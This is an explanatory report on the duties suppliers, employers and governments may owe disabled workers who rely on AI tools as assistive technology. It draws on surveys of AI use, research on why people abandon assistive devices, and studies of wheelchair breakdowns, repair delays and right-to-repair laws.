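# Reliability obligations for AI that disabled people depend on as assistive technology

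## Assistive technology and the AI tools disabled workers use

Assistive technology is any product or service that a disabled person uses to maintain or improve what they can do, whether or not its maker intended it for that purpose. Long-standing examples include wheelchairs, hearing aids and screen readers (programs that speak the contents of a screen aloud). Many disabled people now also do their jobs with newer AI systems that describe pictures, caption speech, draft text and organise tasks. Most of these systems run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change them or switch them off while people still rely on them. Reliability obligations are the duties that suppliers, employers and governments may have towards those people: to keep a tool running, keep its behaviour stable, and provide notice and some way of carrying on when it ends.

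### What counts as assistive technology

The U.S. Code defines an assistive technology device by its use. In wording that Congress last revised in 2022, the term covers an item, piece of equipment or product system that "is used to increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities" of people with disabilities, whether it was bought off the shelf, modified or made to order. However, the definition belongs to a statute that funds state assistive technology programmes, and it does not by itself impose any obligation on the maker of a chatbot.

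*Assistive technology*, an overview from the World Health Organization's (WHO) European office, defines an assistive product more narrowly, as one whose "primary purpose" is to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence. Software can qualify. A 2024 WHO fact sheet, also titled *Assistive technology*, lists captioning, speech recognition and time-management programs alongside wheelchairs and white canes. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably doesn't qualify, because OpenAI offers it to everyone for almost any task.

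Some disabled people use general chatbots as assistive devices. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One blind participant uploads PDFs that a screen reader cannot handle and tells ChatGPT to read them out word for word. Another participant, who has a mobility and a speech disability, has written standing instructions for the assistant to put computer commands in boxes, ready to copy. Robin Christopherson of the British disability charity AbilityNet writes in *Everyone's talking to ChatGPT* (2025) that a few typed or spoken sentences can now do what once took specialist software or another person's help.

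The use test is the more helpful of the two for questions of reliability, because what a blind worker loses when a tool fails depends on what the worker was doing with it, not on how the supplier markets it. An awkward consequence is that a company can become a supplier of assistive technology without intending to, and without knowing which of its customers rely on the product in this way.

### What the tools do at work

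Workers can send a picture to an AI system and get back a description that a screen reader can read aloud. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Almost all of them used AI to interpret flow charts, diagrams, tables or screenshots of code. Some used general chatbots, and others used products for blind people, such as Be My AI or Picture Smart, a feature of the JAWS screen reader. Their confidence in the descriptions varied with the picture. One interviewee was 80 or 90% confident for simple material such as tables and bar charts, while another called flow charts the worst case. Wrong descriptions are hard for a blind reader to catch.

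A working day for a blind software engineer might go as follows. Each step comes from the interviews, though from different people.

An engineer who uses a screen reader might rely on AI several times in a working day. In the morning, a colleague sends a screenshot of some code. The screen reader cannot read text inside an image, so the engineer presses a key combination that sends the picture to an AI system and gets the code back as text. Next, a 1,000-line program will not run. Checking it character by character would take all day, so the engineer pastes it into ChatGPT, learns that line 998 lacks parentheses, and fixes it. A chatbot then restructures a badly tagged PDF of technical documentation into a format that the screen reader can navigate. In the afternoon, the team reviews the design of a new screen. Before AI, one interviewee could only ask colleagues in such meetings to describe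 everything that was and was not there. Now the engineer can ask an AI tool whether a given element exists, and can criticise the design along with everyone else. Before the last video call, the engineer uses AI to check that they are facing straight into the camera.

Most of these steps have a fallback, meaning a second way to do the task when the usual tool is unavailable. The engineer could ask a sighted colleague or write a small program. Interviewees told Cha and colleagues that each request for help made the next one harder to make, and that they often built their own tools outside working hours. Some tasks may have no fallback. One man said that sighted programmers can turn to resources like video tutorials, which are much harder for blind people to use, and that he might either learn programming through AI or not learn it at all.

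Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) note in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* that many common applications now include automatic captions, which turn speech into text as people talk. People increasingly rely on these captions for access, but deaf and hard-of-hearing users have consistently reported serious problems with them. *Deaf in AI* (2025) describes an imagined day in the life of a deaf professional who uses live captions and a remote sign language interpreter side by side in online meetings. The captions often garble the jargon, and the interpreter struggles to keep up because they don't know the subject. If the worker lost either one, they would have to rely on the other, which was already inadequate.

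Some disabled workers use AI writing help for reasons specific to their disability. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) summarises research on neurodivergent people, including those with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One of their main uses of AI was to hide neurodivergent traits and write the way others expected them to. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues (2026) describe their own team of five through composite characters. One, a neurodivergent graduate student who has episodes of chronic pain, lets AI features finish emails and reschedule appointments but refuses to use AI for research writing, for fear of losing the skill. A person may rely heavily on a tool for one part of a job while avoiding it for another.

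Planning and memory support is the least visible of the main uses. Some people know what they have to do but cannot begin, or cannot put the steps in order. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users, describes one person in that state who put every outstanding task into ChatGPT and asked for help setting priorities. *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) describes a purpose-built tool that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A software engineer with ADHD who tried it for two weeks said it helped him start tasks, break them into parts and finish them. This was a short trial with one person, and people with knowledge of ADHD who assessed the tool were more cautious about whether it would help anyone finish tasks.

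Many assistants can also carry facts from one conversation to the next. Seven of the 12 people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed this because they did not have to explain their disability or bodily needs again each time. A worker who has to switch products, however, may have to rebuild that store of facts and instructions.

### How common these uses are

Figures on AI use by disabled workers come from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit. It surveyed 1,735 adults across the United States between 1 July and 15 October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the general results. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026) analyses the answers about employment from 1,374 respondents who had worked for pay, 57% of them disabled.

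Of these workers, 68% used AI at work, with no difference between disabled and nondisabled people. The most common purposes were also the same for both groups: writing (71%), research (63%) and note-taking (44%). The groups differed in their use of AI to replace sight or hearing.

| Use of AI at work | Disabled workers | Nondisabled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | 32% | 13% |
| Captioning | 25% | 14% |

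The survey recruited people who already used AI at least occasionally, so 68% is not an estimate for the whole workforce. A Gallup poll that Shock and Silverman cite found that at the end of 2025, 49% of US workers never used AI in their jobs. The respondents were also better educated than the population, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Blind and low-vision people made up about a third of the disabled respondents to the full survey, which probably raises the figure for visual description. The survey also counted voice assistants such as Siri and older automatic captioning as AI.

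The percentages for particular uses probably refer to workers who use AI rather than to all workers, because the share using AI for writing, 71%, is larger than the share using AI at work at all. Shock and Silverman do not say which group they refer to. If this reading is right, about 22% of all the disabled workers in the sample used AI for visual description on the job, and 17% used it for captioning.

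More important for the question of obligations, the study measures use but not how many people would be unable to work without the tool. A blind employee who has AI describe the occasional photograph counts the same as one who needs it for every meeting. Interviews suggest that dependence varies widely. One of Cha and colleagues' interviewees paid for a subscription because the job took so much longer without AI, which is a serious burden but different from being unable to do the job. A blind participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues could be cautious with AI because they had a sighted spouse, a paid visual interpreting service and decades of experience with other methods, and pointed out that many people lack such resources.

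In the same survey, 42% of workers said their employer provided AI for the job, 52% said it did not, and 6% were unsure. Much of the AI used at work therefore does not come from employers.

### From developer to worker

All these products rely on a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or sound to produce an output for a given input. The developer is the company that trains the model and runs it as a service. An app maker builds a product that uses the model through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for software to send the model a request and receive the result. When a blind worker photographs a printed page, the app sends the image through the API to the developer's computers, the model generates a description, and the app returns it to the worker's phone. The employer may have bought the app, merely allowed it, or forbidden it.

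Madan and colleagues cite, among other commercial tools, an AI interpreter from Aira, a company that provides visual interpreting for blind people. Aira makes the app, but the interpreter runs on Project Astra, which Google developed. A worker who uses the interpreter deals with Aira, or with an employer that has bought the service, and may never have had contact with Google about it.

The chain can be shorter. When a worker opens ChatGPT in a browser, the developer is also the app maker. Five of Cha and colleagues' interviewees had built their own AI tools, and some interviewees called a model's API directly to avoid chatbot websites that worked badly with a screen reader. These workers were in effect their own app makers and had nobody else to call when something broke. Other workers take the employer out of the chain. Eight interviewees worked for companies that banned generative AI, and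 five of them admitted to using it anyway.

Workers can lose access to an AI tool even when their employer has approved it and the model and app are working. One worker who is blind and has ADHD told Shock and Silverman about an approved accommodation (a change an employer makes so that a disabled person can do the job) that provided access to meeting transcripts and AI summaries. The accommodation did not work when the person running the meeting lacked the necessary administrator rights.

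Each link normally has its own contract. A developer may sign a service level agreement with an app maker, which promises a certain uptime and states the remedy for missing it. Uptime is the share of a period in which a service works. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, and 99% allows a little over seven hours. The agreement binds the two parties who made it, and the worker is usually not one of them. A failure at any link can also leave the worker without the tool. If an app and the model beneath it each achieve 99.9% uptime and fail at different times, the worker gets about 99.8%, or some 86 minutes a month without the tool.

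Developers often replace their models. A pinned version is a fixed copy of a model that a customer can keep calling after newer versions come out, which lets an app maker test the next version before moving its users over. People who use a chatbot through its website generally cannot pin a version. Even a pinned version is temporary, because developers set a retirement date after which nobody can use the model. Deprecation is the announcement of this date.

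### How such a tool can fail its user

If the developer's service goes down during the design review, every app that depends on it may go down too, and the engineer will have to go back to asking colleagues what is on the screen. The outage may be short, but the meeting will continue during it.

A tool can also keep running but become worse at something it used to do, a change called a regression. A new version of the model may describe diagrams less fully than the old one did, or an app update may remove the labels that let a screen reader find buttons. A worker may discover a regression only after relying on a bad result.

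Finally, a supplier can withdraw the tool, by choice or because it has gone out of business. The worker then has to replace the tool rather than wait for it to return. If only the underlying model is retired, the app maker can move the app to a newer model and keep selling it. The worker still has the app, but it may suddenly behave differently.

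## Why people stop using assistive devices

Researchers were studying why people stop using wheelchairs, hearing aids and magnifiers long before chatbots were in common use. They call a user's decision to stop using an assistive device "abandonment". Their findings are useful for AI tools because they show what people need from a device after the first few weeks. However, researchers have sometimes recorded devices that suppliers took away as ones that users gave up, and this distinction is important when deciding what obligations apply.

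### The 1993 survey

*Predictors of assistive technology abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they chose and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other devices, and abandonment was most common in the first year and after five years of use.

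The 29.3% abandonment rate is a share of devices, not people. Someone who kept using a wheelchair and a hearing aid but stopped using a walking frame would contribute two devices in use and one abandoned.

Phillips and Zhao found four factors that were significantly related to abandonment:

- Nobody had properly considered the user's opinion when selecting the device.
- The device was easy to obtain.
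- The device performed poorly.
- The user's needs or priorities had changed.

The second factor, easy procurement, is surprising because easy access is normally good. A likely explanation is that people often get easily obtained devices without an assessment, and discover only at home that the device does not suit them. But the survey measured an association, so it cannot show that easy procurement causes abandonment.

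*Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that, of the four factors, changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment. It notes that needs can change in different ways. Macular degeneration gets steadily worse, a Parkinson's tremor may increase until a doctor adjusts the medication, and a person with dyslexia may spell worse when tired. A device that is hard to reconfigure cannot keep up with these changes.

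These results fit Marcia Scherer's model, which many accessibility researchers use. According to the summary in *Minor Resistance*, a study of the politics of adopting assistive technology, people abandon a device when they are mismatched with the surroundings in which they use it. Hocking, an occupational therapy researcher, observed in the late 1990s that advice on abandonment concentrated on training and follow-up, and argued that abandonment also had to do with identity and with whether people saw themselves as disabled.

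### Why the rates differ so much

Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026), in *From abandonment to adoption*, give an overall abandonment rate of about 29%, based on research from the 1980s and 1990s, and a range of 17% to 50% for optical aids. Their highest figure is 78%, for hearing aids. They call this figure contemporary but cite the 2005 edition of a book by Scherer. Petrie and colleagues give the same figure as an upper limit and trace it to the book's 1996 edition and a 1999 conference paper. The 78% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people give up hearing aids today.

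Two studies of low-vision aids found very different rates of continued use. In *Compliance With the Use of Low-Vision Aids in a Greek Population*, 74 of 75 people were still using their aid a year after their final session, although 11 used it rarely. The one person who had stopped had lost more sight. In *Artificial vision*, Nguyen, Koopman and colleagues (2021) lent 20 Dutch patients an OrCam, a small camera that clips to glasses and reads text aloud. After about five weeks, the patients' scores for reading and other close-up tasks had clearly improved, but only three kept using the device. Patients' reasons for not continuing included the price, missing features and phone apps that read text aloud, which 16 of the 20 already had.

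The Dutch patients had borrowed the OrCam for a trial, so they were turning down a new device rather than giving up one they had come to depend on over years. If their result counts as abandonment, the rate is 85%, compared with 1.3% in Greece.

Studies also differ in what they count as stopping. Phillips and Zhao counted only devices that people had completely abandoned. Barak Ventura and colleagues also count replacing a device with one of a very different type, so a blind person who swaps an electronic magnifier for an image-description app has abandoned the magnifier. Research on information systems often uses a broader term, discontinuance. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) defines it in a way that can include using a technology less or merely intending to stop. One study could therefore count a worker who still relies on captions every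 day but has cut back on AI note-taking as a satisfied user, while another could count the same worker as a case of discontinuance.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most studies ask people to look back. Petrie and colleagues complain that the only record of someone abandoning a device is typically a narrative account, sometimes written long after the event. To address this, they piloted a phone app that asks users of mobility aids seven times a day what they are doing, whether they are using the aid and whether it is causing problems. They had not yet used it in a field study. Studies that collect data only once cannot establish whether a person's low opinion of an aid came before or after they put it away. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) used this design to look for psychosocial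 factors associated with stopping.

Papers also repeat old figures. *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026), a study of how people with visual impairments make their own devices with AI, cites earlier work for a rate of more than 35%, but this figure combines devices that people never used with those they gave up. *Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies*, a recent systematic review of 95 qualitative studies on the care of older adults, identifies barriers such as cost, stigma and poor functionality. Because the studies are qualitative, the review can help explain why people hesitate or stop, but it cannot provide a separate rate for devices that people gave up.

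A more basic problem is that a simple count of people who stopped using a device treats every case as a failure, though stopping may be a success. Zhou, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, surveyed 501 autistic adults in the United States. Of the 99 who gave a clear reason for having stopped using some assistive technology, 57 found fault with the technology, while 42 had outgrown it or wanted to manage without it. One had used a tool to practise eye contact and felt they had learned all they could.

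People who stop using a device because they no longer need it can have other reasons too. Ro, An and colleagues (2026), in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, found that better physical function was one reason people stopped using the walkers and other equipment they had used in hospital. For most of these devices, though, cost, bulk or a switch to something else was also a reason.

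A low abandonment rate does not prove that a tool works well, because people may keep using it only because they have no alternative. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026), a focus-group study of 20 disabled people, many participants were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it out of necessity.

### Giving up a tool and losing one

Three different events can appear in the data as abandonment. People may give up a device because it no longer helps them, perhaps because their needs have changed or something better has come out. They may give up a device that would still help if it worked reliably. The third event is withdrawal, in which the supplier ends the product or its support while people still use it and may want to continue for years.

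Asking people only whether they still use a device doesn't reveal why they stopped. Suppose a blind worker says in a survey that they no longer use an app that describes charts. If colleagues have started sending the underlying tables, which a screen reader can handle, the worker no longer needs the app and the supplier has done nothing wrong. If the app kept failing in meetings, the worker still needs descriptions and has a complaint about the service. If the supplier closed the app, the worker didn't choose to stop.

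Researchers have confused choosing to stop using a technology with losing access to it. *User-Centered Insights into Assistive Navigation Technologies for Individuals with Visual Impairment* (2025) includes a small survey in which only one person gave a usable answer about giving up a specialised navigation device. The device gave feedback by vibration, and the "reason for abandonment" was discontinued access. Barak Ventura and colleagues likewise discuss Microsoft's decision to end Soundscape, a navigation app, in an article about abandonment, though they blame inconsistent support from companies.

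Barak Ventura and colleagues note that insurers often see abandoned devices as wasted money and may refuse to pay for others. If an insurer's records do not separate abandonment by the user from withdrawal by the maker, a person who loses a device because its maker closed down could have trouble getting funding for the next one.

In the 1993 survey, poor performance could likewise mean that a device was never much good at the task, which is a problem of design or selection, or that it was good but kept breaking, which is a problem of reliability. The survey supports the claim that people abandon devices that perform badly, but it does not show how much of this is due to breakdowns. Repair records, such as those for wheelchairs, are better evidence for that.

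### Which findings carry over to AI tools

Easy procurement seems to apply directly to AI chatbots. A worker can start using one within minutes, often for free, without a prescription, an assessment or a trained person to set it up. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 87% of respondents had never received professional help getting or using assistive technology. Many of the tools they mentioned were ordinary consumer products such as reminder apps and smart speakers. Barak Ventura and colleagues point out that many apps come without training.

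Many disabled people will therefore probably try an AI tool and drop it within weeks. This is mostly harmless. Someone who spends ten minutes with a free chatbot and finds it useless has lost much less than someone whose insurer has paid for the wrong wheelchair. Such early abandonment is weak grounds for placing any duty on the supplier. The people with the most at stake are those who kept using the tool and built their working habits around it.

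The finding about users' opinions also applies to chatbots, though less obviously. People who choose their own chatbot have full say at the start. They have less if their employer approves only one product, and usually none when the supplier replaces the model behind it. To the user, such a replacement can be like receiving a different device that somebody else selected. The 1993 survey did not study anything like this, but the analogy suggests that consulting users before a major change might matter as well as consulting them at the start.

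AI tools may adapt to changed needs better than older devices do. A worker whose pain or fatigue varies from day to day can ask a chatbot for shorter answers in the afternoon, without needing a technician to reconfigure anything. Stigma may also be a smaller problem, because a disabled worker using a chatbot looks like any other user. One of Zhou and colleagues' respondents said they would use assistive technology more if it did not risk showing their boss that they were autistic.

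The comparison with older devices is weakest on performance. A cane can wear out, but its manufacturer cannot alter it overnight, as the supplier of an AI tool can. A change that improves the tool for most customers may make it worse for a particular disabled user. One person in Zhou and colleagues' survey had stopped using a tool because it became cumbersome and "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". The survey does not identify the tool, which may not have used AI.

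People abandon physical devices at a high rate in the first year, plausibly because they find out that the device does not suit them. The rate rises after five years, perhaps because of wear or changes in the person. AI tools may not follow this pattern, because a worker whose tool changes substantially every few months may have to find out again and again whether it still suits them, however long they have had it.

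### People who have given up an AI tool

No study appears to have followed disabled people from when they started using an AI tool for assistive purposes until they gave it up. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe research on the abandonment of digital assistive technology as particularly scarce, and say that current concerns about AI are hypotheses that still need testing. The large American Foundation for the Blind survey cannot provide this evidence, because its sample of current AI users left out anyone who had tried AI and stopped altogether.

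In a related study of queer and disabled fiction writers, *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a few had tried generative AI and stopped because the results disappointed them. They were testing it as a writing tool, not using it to get around a barrier. The study of discontinuance among English learners, mentioned above, concerns university students who can quietly drop an AI tool because nobody requires them to use it. They don't depend on it the way a deaf employee depends on captions to follow a meeting.

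The closest evidence concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI temporarily removed the model in August 2025, and users then found ChatGPT automatically switching some of their requests to another model, a practice known as routing. Duchesne and Xu (2025) surveyed current and former users that December for *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*. Of 94 former users with a disability or health condition, 65% said routing had directly caused them to leave, and another 18% called the disruption severe. Former users were also more likely than current ones to describe GPT-4o as a significant or essential accessibility aid (75% versus 59%). However, Duchesne and Xu asked the two groups this question differently, and they acknowledge that this probably led them to undercount heavy reliance among current users.

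These percentages do not measure how common such departures are, because Duchesne and Xu recruited respondents through a social media campaign to keep GPT-4o and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Both researchers also belong to the campaign and use the model as an accessibility aid. The survey is still evidence that some disabled people have left an AI service because the supplier changed it. They count as having abandoned ChatGPT, since OpenAI still offered it to them, but a count of departures alone would not show what OpenAI had changed.

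Barak Ventura and colleagues propose measuring how many people still use a tool after 30, 90 and 365 days, and studying usage logs, which would avoid errors of memory. To separate abandonment from unreliability and withdrawal, researchers would also need to know the dates of outages and model changes, and to ask people why they stopped.

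## What happens when an assistive device breaks down

The best evidence of how a broken assistive device harms its user comes from studies of wheelchairs. Since 2004, researchers in the United States have been asking wheelchair users how often their chairs break down and what happens when they do. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who depend on AI tools, so the wheelchair findings are a reasonable starting point for judging how much harm an AI failure does.

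### The wheelchair surveys

Most of the figures come from the Spinal Cord Injury Model Systems, a group of federally funded US centres that treat patients and carry out research. A 2012 study of 726 people who used a wheelchair for at least 40 hours a week compared answers from two periods. Newswise's *Medicare Reimbursement Chances May Contribute to Increased Rates of Breakdowns and Consequences* (2012), a press release about the study, reports that the average number of repairs per person in six months rose from 1.03 in 2004–2006 to 1.42 in 2006–2011.

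In 2016, Toro, Worobey and colleagues published a survey of 591 people at nine centres who used their wheelchairs heavily. Of the 377 who had needed a repair in the previous six months, 104 suffered at least one adverse consequence, including 69 who were stranded. In a 2021 survey of 533 users, the consequences lasted a median of five days, and the middle half of the answers ranged from two days to about 17. In *Wheelchair Repairs*, Worobey, Canter and colleagues (2025) studied waiting times among 301 users who had all had at least one repair.

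| Survey | Users | Breakdown or repair in six months | Suffered a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 study, answers from 2004–2006 | 726 in both periods together | 45% | 22% |
| 2012 study, answers from 2006–2011 | (as above) | 53% | 30.5% |
| Toro and colleagues | 591 | 63.8% | 27.6% of those needing a repair |
| 2021 survey | 533 | 56% | 42% of those reporting a repair |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Newswise does not state whether the 22% and 30.5% refer to all users or only to those whose chairs broke down. The surveys also counted different consequences. The 2012 study counted being stranded, being injured, missing work or school, and missing a medical appointment, according to the SCIRE Project (2024), which reviews research on spinal cord injury. The 2021 survey also counted having to use a backup chair, so a person who spent a week in an old, uncomfortable chair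 but went to work as usual would count as harmed in 2021 but not in 2012. The mix of manual and powered chairs also affects the figures, because powered chairs cause more problems.

The rise from 45% to 53% is the best evidence that breakdowns became more common, because both figures come from one continuing survey. The later figures show no clear trend, and the 2021 figure is lower than the 2016 one. Lynn Worobey, who worked on several of these studies, gives a much higher number in *Wheelchair Repair, Equity & the Push for a Better System* (2026), a podcast from the rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab. In the newest data, about 80% of users had a breakdown in six months, and about 40% suffered serious consequences. Worobey suspects that poor quality and a lack of preventive maintenance are among the causes.

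The surveys do support the claim that more than half of these users have had a breakdown in any given six months since 2006. But all of them had spinal cord injuries. Someone who uses a wheelchair only for long distances would probably have fewer breakdowns and suffer less from them.

### What a breakdown does to the user

Among people in the 2021 survey who suffered a consequence, 27% were stranded at home, 12% were stuck in bed and 9% were stranded somewhere else, according to Harvard Health's *Millions rely on wheelchairs for mobility, but repair delays are hurting users*. Breakdowns also make people miss work. GBH News' *Disability advocates rally in Boston for faster wheelchair repairs* (2026) quotes William Fahey, a ticket taker at professional sports games, who had missed work while waiting nine months for a part. Lee Tempest, a research coordinator who appears on the podcast with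 Worobey, has had to work from home because a broken chair couldn't handle the trip. Tempest also takes days off to wait for technicians, who may give an arrival window of eight to three.

The effects on health can be severe. GBH News' *Mass. wheelchair users wait months for simple repairs* (2026) reports that Destiny Maxam's chair lost its steering in 2023. She spent months in a bed that could not tilt, as her chair did, to protect her weakened lungs, and she developed pneumonia. In *Wheelchair users say private equity is making repairs harder* (Smith, 2026), Maxam recalls coming off a ventilator after two weeks and checking her phone for a call from the supplier about an appointment. The supplier had not called, and the repair took almost five months.

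One case cannot show how common such outcomes are. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* (Mhatre, Pearlman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that links wheelchair breakdowns to pressure injuries, hospital stays and poorer self-rated health. This may be partly because people in worse health have more complicated chairs that break more often.

In their own study, Mhatre and colleagues examined 6,470 failures of casters, the small front wheels, in suppliers' repair records. They classed fractures and bent parts as high-risk failures, and worn tyres and faulty bearings as low-risk ones. A fractured caster can tip the user out of the chair. The high-risk share was about twice as large for tilt-in-space chairs, which support people who have difficulty sitting, as for the ultralight chairs that more active people use. This suggests that the people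 least able to cope with a failure tend to have the more dangerous ones. The records left out chairs whose casters had not failed, so they can't be used to work out how often casters fail.

### Delay and the lack of a spare

The fault may be trivial, and much of the harm comes from waiting for a repair. Worobey and colleagues found a median wait of 14 days for completed repairs. Of their respondents, 76% had all the necessary repairs done, 7% had some, and 14% had none. Repairs most often went unfinished because the supplier failed to complete them after the user got in touch.

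Respondents were more likely to suffer each kind of consequence except injury when a supplier did the repair. Suppliers may have received the harder jobs, so this does not prove that waiting for them caused the difference, though it is consistent with users' complaints.

A 14-day wait does not necessarily mean 14 days of harm, because a chair with a worn tyre can still roll and some people have another chair. Lisa Iezzoni, the physician who wrote the Harvard Health article, cannot walk and keeps a scooter on each floor of her house. When the upstairs scooter began to smoke on a Friday afternoon, her husband carried up the one from downstairs. She was confined to that floor until Tuesday, when a small local company whose owner she knew had fixed the broken scooter. If she had owned only one scooter and her supplier had taken two weeks, the same electrical fault could have kept her in bed for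 all of that time.

A spare wheelchair is often a poor substitute. Tempest notes that people's weight and posture change, so a chair from five years ago may no longer fit. New users may not have an old chair, because Medicare (US public insurance for older people and some disabled people) and most other insurers replace complex wheelchairs only every five years. Newswise reports that users from racial and ethnic minorities were less likely than white users to have a backup.

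### Why repairs take so long

Two companies, Numotion and National Seating & Mobility, dominate the supply of complex wheelchairs in the United States. According to industry figures cited by CT Mirror, they hold roughly half of the national market and over 90% of Connecticut's. A user whose supplier is slow may therefore have no other supplier to call. Both companies belong to private equity firms, which buy companies to restructure and resell them.

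The way insurers pay for repairs gives suppliers little reason to hurry. KFF Health News' *Despite a First-Ever ‘Right-to-Repair’ Law* explains that suppliers make most of their money selling wheelchairs and tend to lose money on repairs. Medicare pays for parts and labour but not for the technician's travel. Kenny Maestas, who lives more than 150 miles from his supplier in Colorado, has to wait until another customer nearby also needs a visit.

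Many insurers also require advance approval for repairs, and suppliers usually wait for it before ordering the part. According to Worobey, an industry study found that insurers approve 97% of these requests and that the step adds about two weeks on average. A National Seating & Mobility representative told Emanuel (2023) that it could add a month or more. A bill that Representative Ayanna Pressley introduced in Congress in June 2026 would abolish this requirement for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

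Insurers generally do not pay for preventive maintenance either, so small problems are left until something breaks. Mhatre and colleagues found that manual chairs that had received more routine servicing had fewer high-risk caster failures, but their regression used only four combinations of manufacturer and model. They also cite stronger evidence from a randomised trial, in which regular check-ups led to fewer accidents.

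Manufacturers and suppliers restrict what other people can repair. Some wheelchairs need a software passcode or a physical key before anyone can work on them, and users who make their own repairs may lose the warranty. KFF Health News describes how Robin Bolduc replaced a worn button that her husband, Bruce Goguen, presses with his head to control his chair. The supplier did not stock the button, and Bolduc expected that going through the supplier would leave Goguen in bed for months. She found the manufacturer, bought several buttons online at $20 each, and plugged one in.

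Worobey says that the disparities in breakdowns by income and race largely disappear among veterans, perhaps because the health system run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs combines full coverage with coordinated repairs. Yet better coverage evidently does not guarantee a quick repair. Mhatre and colleagues cite a 2018 audit of one region of that system, in which about 40% of repairs took more than a month and one caster took 210 days.

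### Right-to-repair laws and their effects

Colorado passed the first US right-to-repair law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. Since 1 January 2023, manufacturers have had to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, embedded software, tools and manuals (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Right To Repair Powered Wheelchairs*, 2022). A manufacturer that refuses could face action for an unfair trade practice (New Mobility, *‘Right to Repair’ Bill Aims to Empower Colorado Power Wheelchair Users*). In return, the law protects manufacturers from liability for other people's faulty repairs (Colorado Revised Statutes, *Powered wheelchair manufacturer obligations regarding services*).

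By August 2025, California, Colorado, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon and Washington had strong right-to-repair laws for wheelchairs, according to Mother Jones' *Wheelchair Users Are Finally Winning the Right to Repair* (2025). Suppliers and manufacturers object that untrained people may make a complicated chair unsafe, and that the laws do not address the real causes of delay. The second objection has some force, because a right to buy a part does not oblige an insurer to pay for it, and many people cannot fit it themselves. In the survey by Toro and colleagues, 40% of manual wheelchair users had done repairs at home, compared with 14% of powered wheelchair users. Matthew Clark, a user in Washington who grew up fixing his own chair, called the laws a "stopgap solution" and told Mother Jones he would rather have insurance pay.

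There is little evidence that the laws have shortened waits. Texas Public Radio (2023) reported that Bolduc and Goguen used to wait weeks for a technician to make small changes to the speed of Goguen's chair. Bolduc then learned that the technician used a smartphone app that only authorised people could use, and the new Colorado law gave the couple grounds to demand it. No study appears to have compared waiting times before and after a law took effect, and Worobey said in June 2026 that such data would still be valuable.

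Enforcement of right-to-repair laws has been weak. Bode (2026), in *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law*, found none in the eight states he listed as having such a law of some kind. The first private lawsuits in Colorado concern cameras and payment terminals, not wheelchairs.

Some states have tried to regulate the repair service itself. A bill pending in Massachusetts in July 2026 would require wheelchair suppliers to respond within one day, order parts within three days of the evaluation and finish repairs within 10 business days. If they expected to take longer, they would have to lend the user a wheelchair. Users could sue for damages. Connecticut has already passed a similar law. National Seating & Mobility objected to the requirement to lend wheelchairs, which would be expensive for highly customised models. This approach is more relevant to AI services than the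 right to repair, because a blind worker cannot fix a developer's computers even with the manual, but could benefit from a repair deadline and a substitute service in the meantime.

### How much harm a breakdown does

The wheelchair evidence suggests that the harm depends on how often the device fails, how long the user goes without it each time, how serious it is to be unable to do the blocked task, and whether there is a fallback. As a rough formula:

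*H = f × d × s × (1 − b)*

Here *H* is the total harm over some period, *f* is the number of failures, and *d* is their average length. The seriousness, *s*, is the harm from each hour or day that the person can't do the task. The share of this harm that the fallback prevents is *b*, which ranges from 0 for no fallback to 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose a wheelchair breaks down twice a year and each repair takes 14 days. Without a spare, the user suffers 28 days of full harm a year. If an old chair kept as a spare prevents three quarters of the harm, the total falls to the equivalent of seven days. Cutting the repair time from 14 days to three and a half would have the same effect.

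The remedies act on different parts of the formula. Better parts and regular maintenance reduce the number of failures. "Lemon laws", which typically entitle a buyer to a refund or replacement when a new product keeps failing, might do the same. In *I believe my wheelchair may be cursed*, Still (2026), a nurse whose nearly new chair broke repeatedly, wants Pennsylvania to adopt such laws for wheelchairs. Repair deadlines shorten each failure, and loan chairs provide a fallback. A supplier can do little about how serious the blocked task is, but it could repair the chair of someone stuck in bed before that of someone with a loose armrest.

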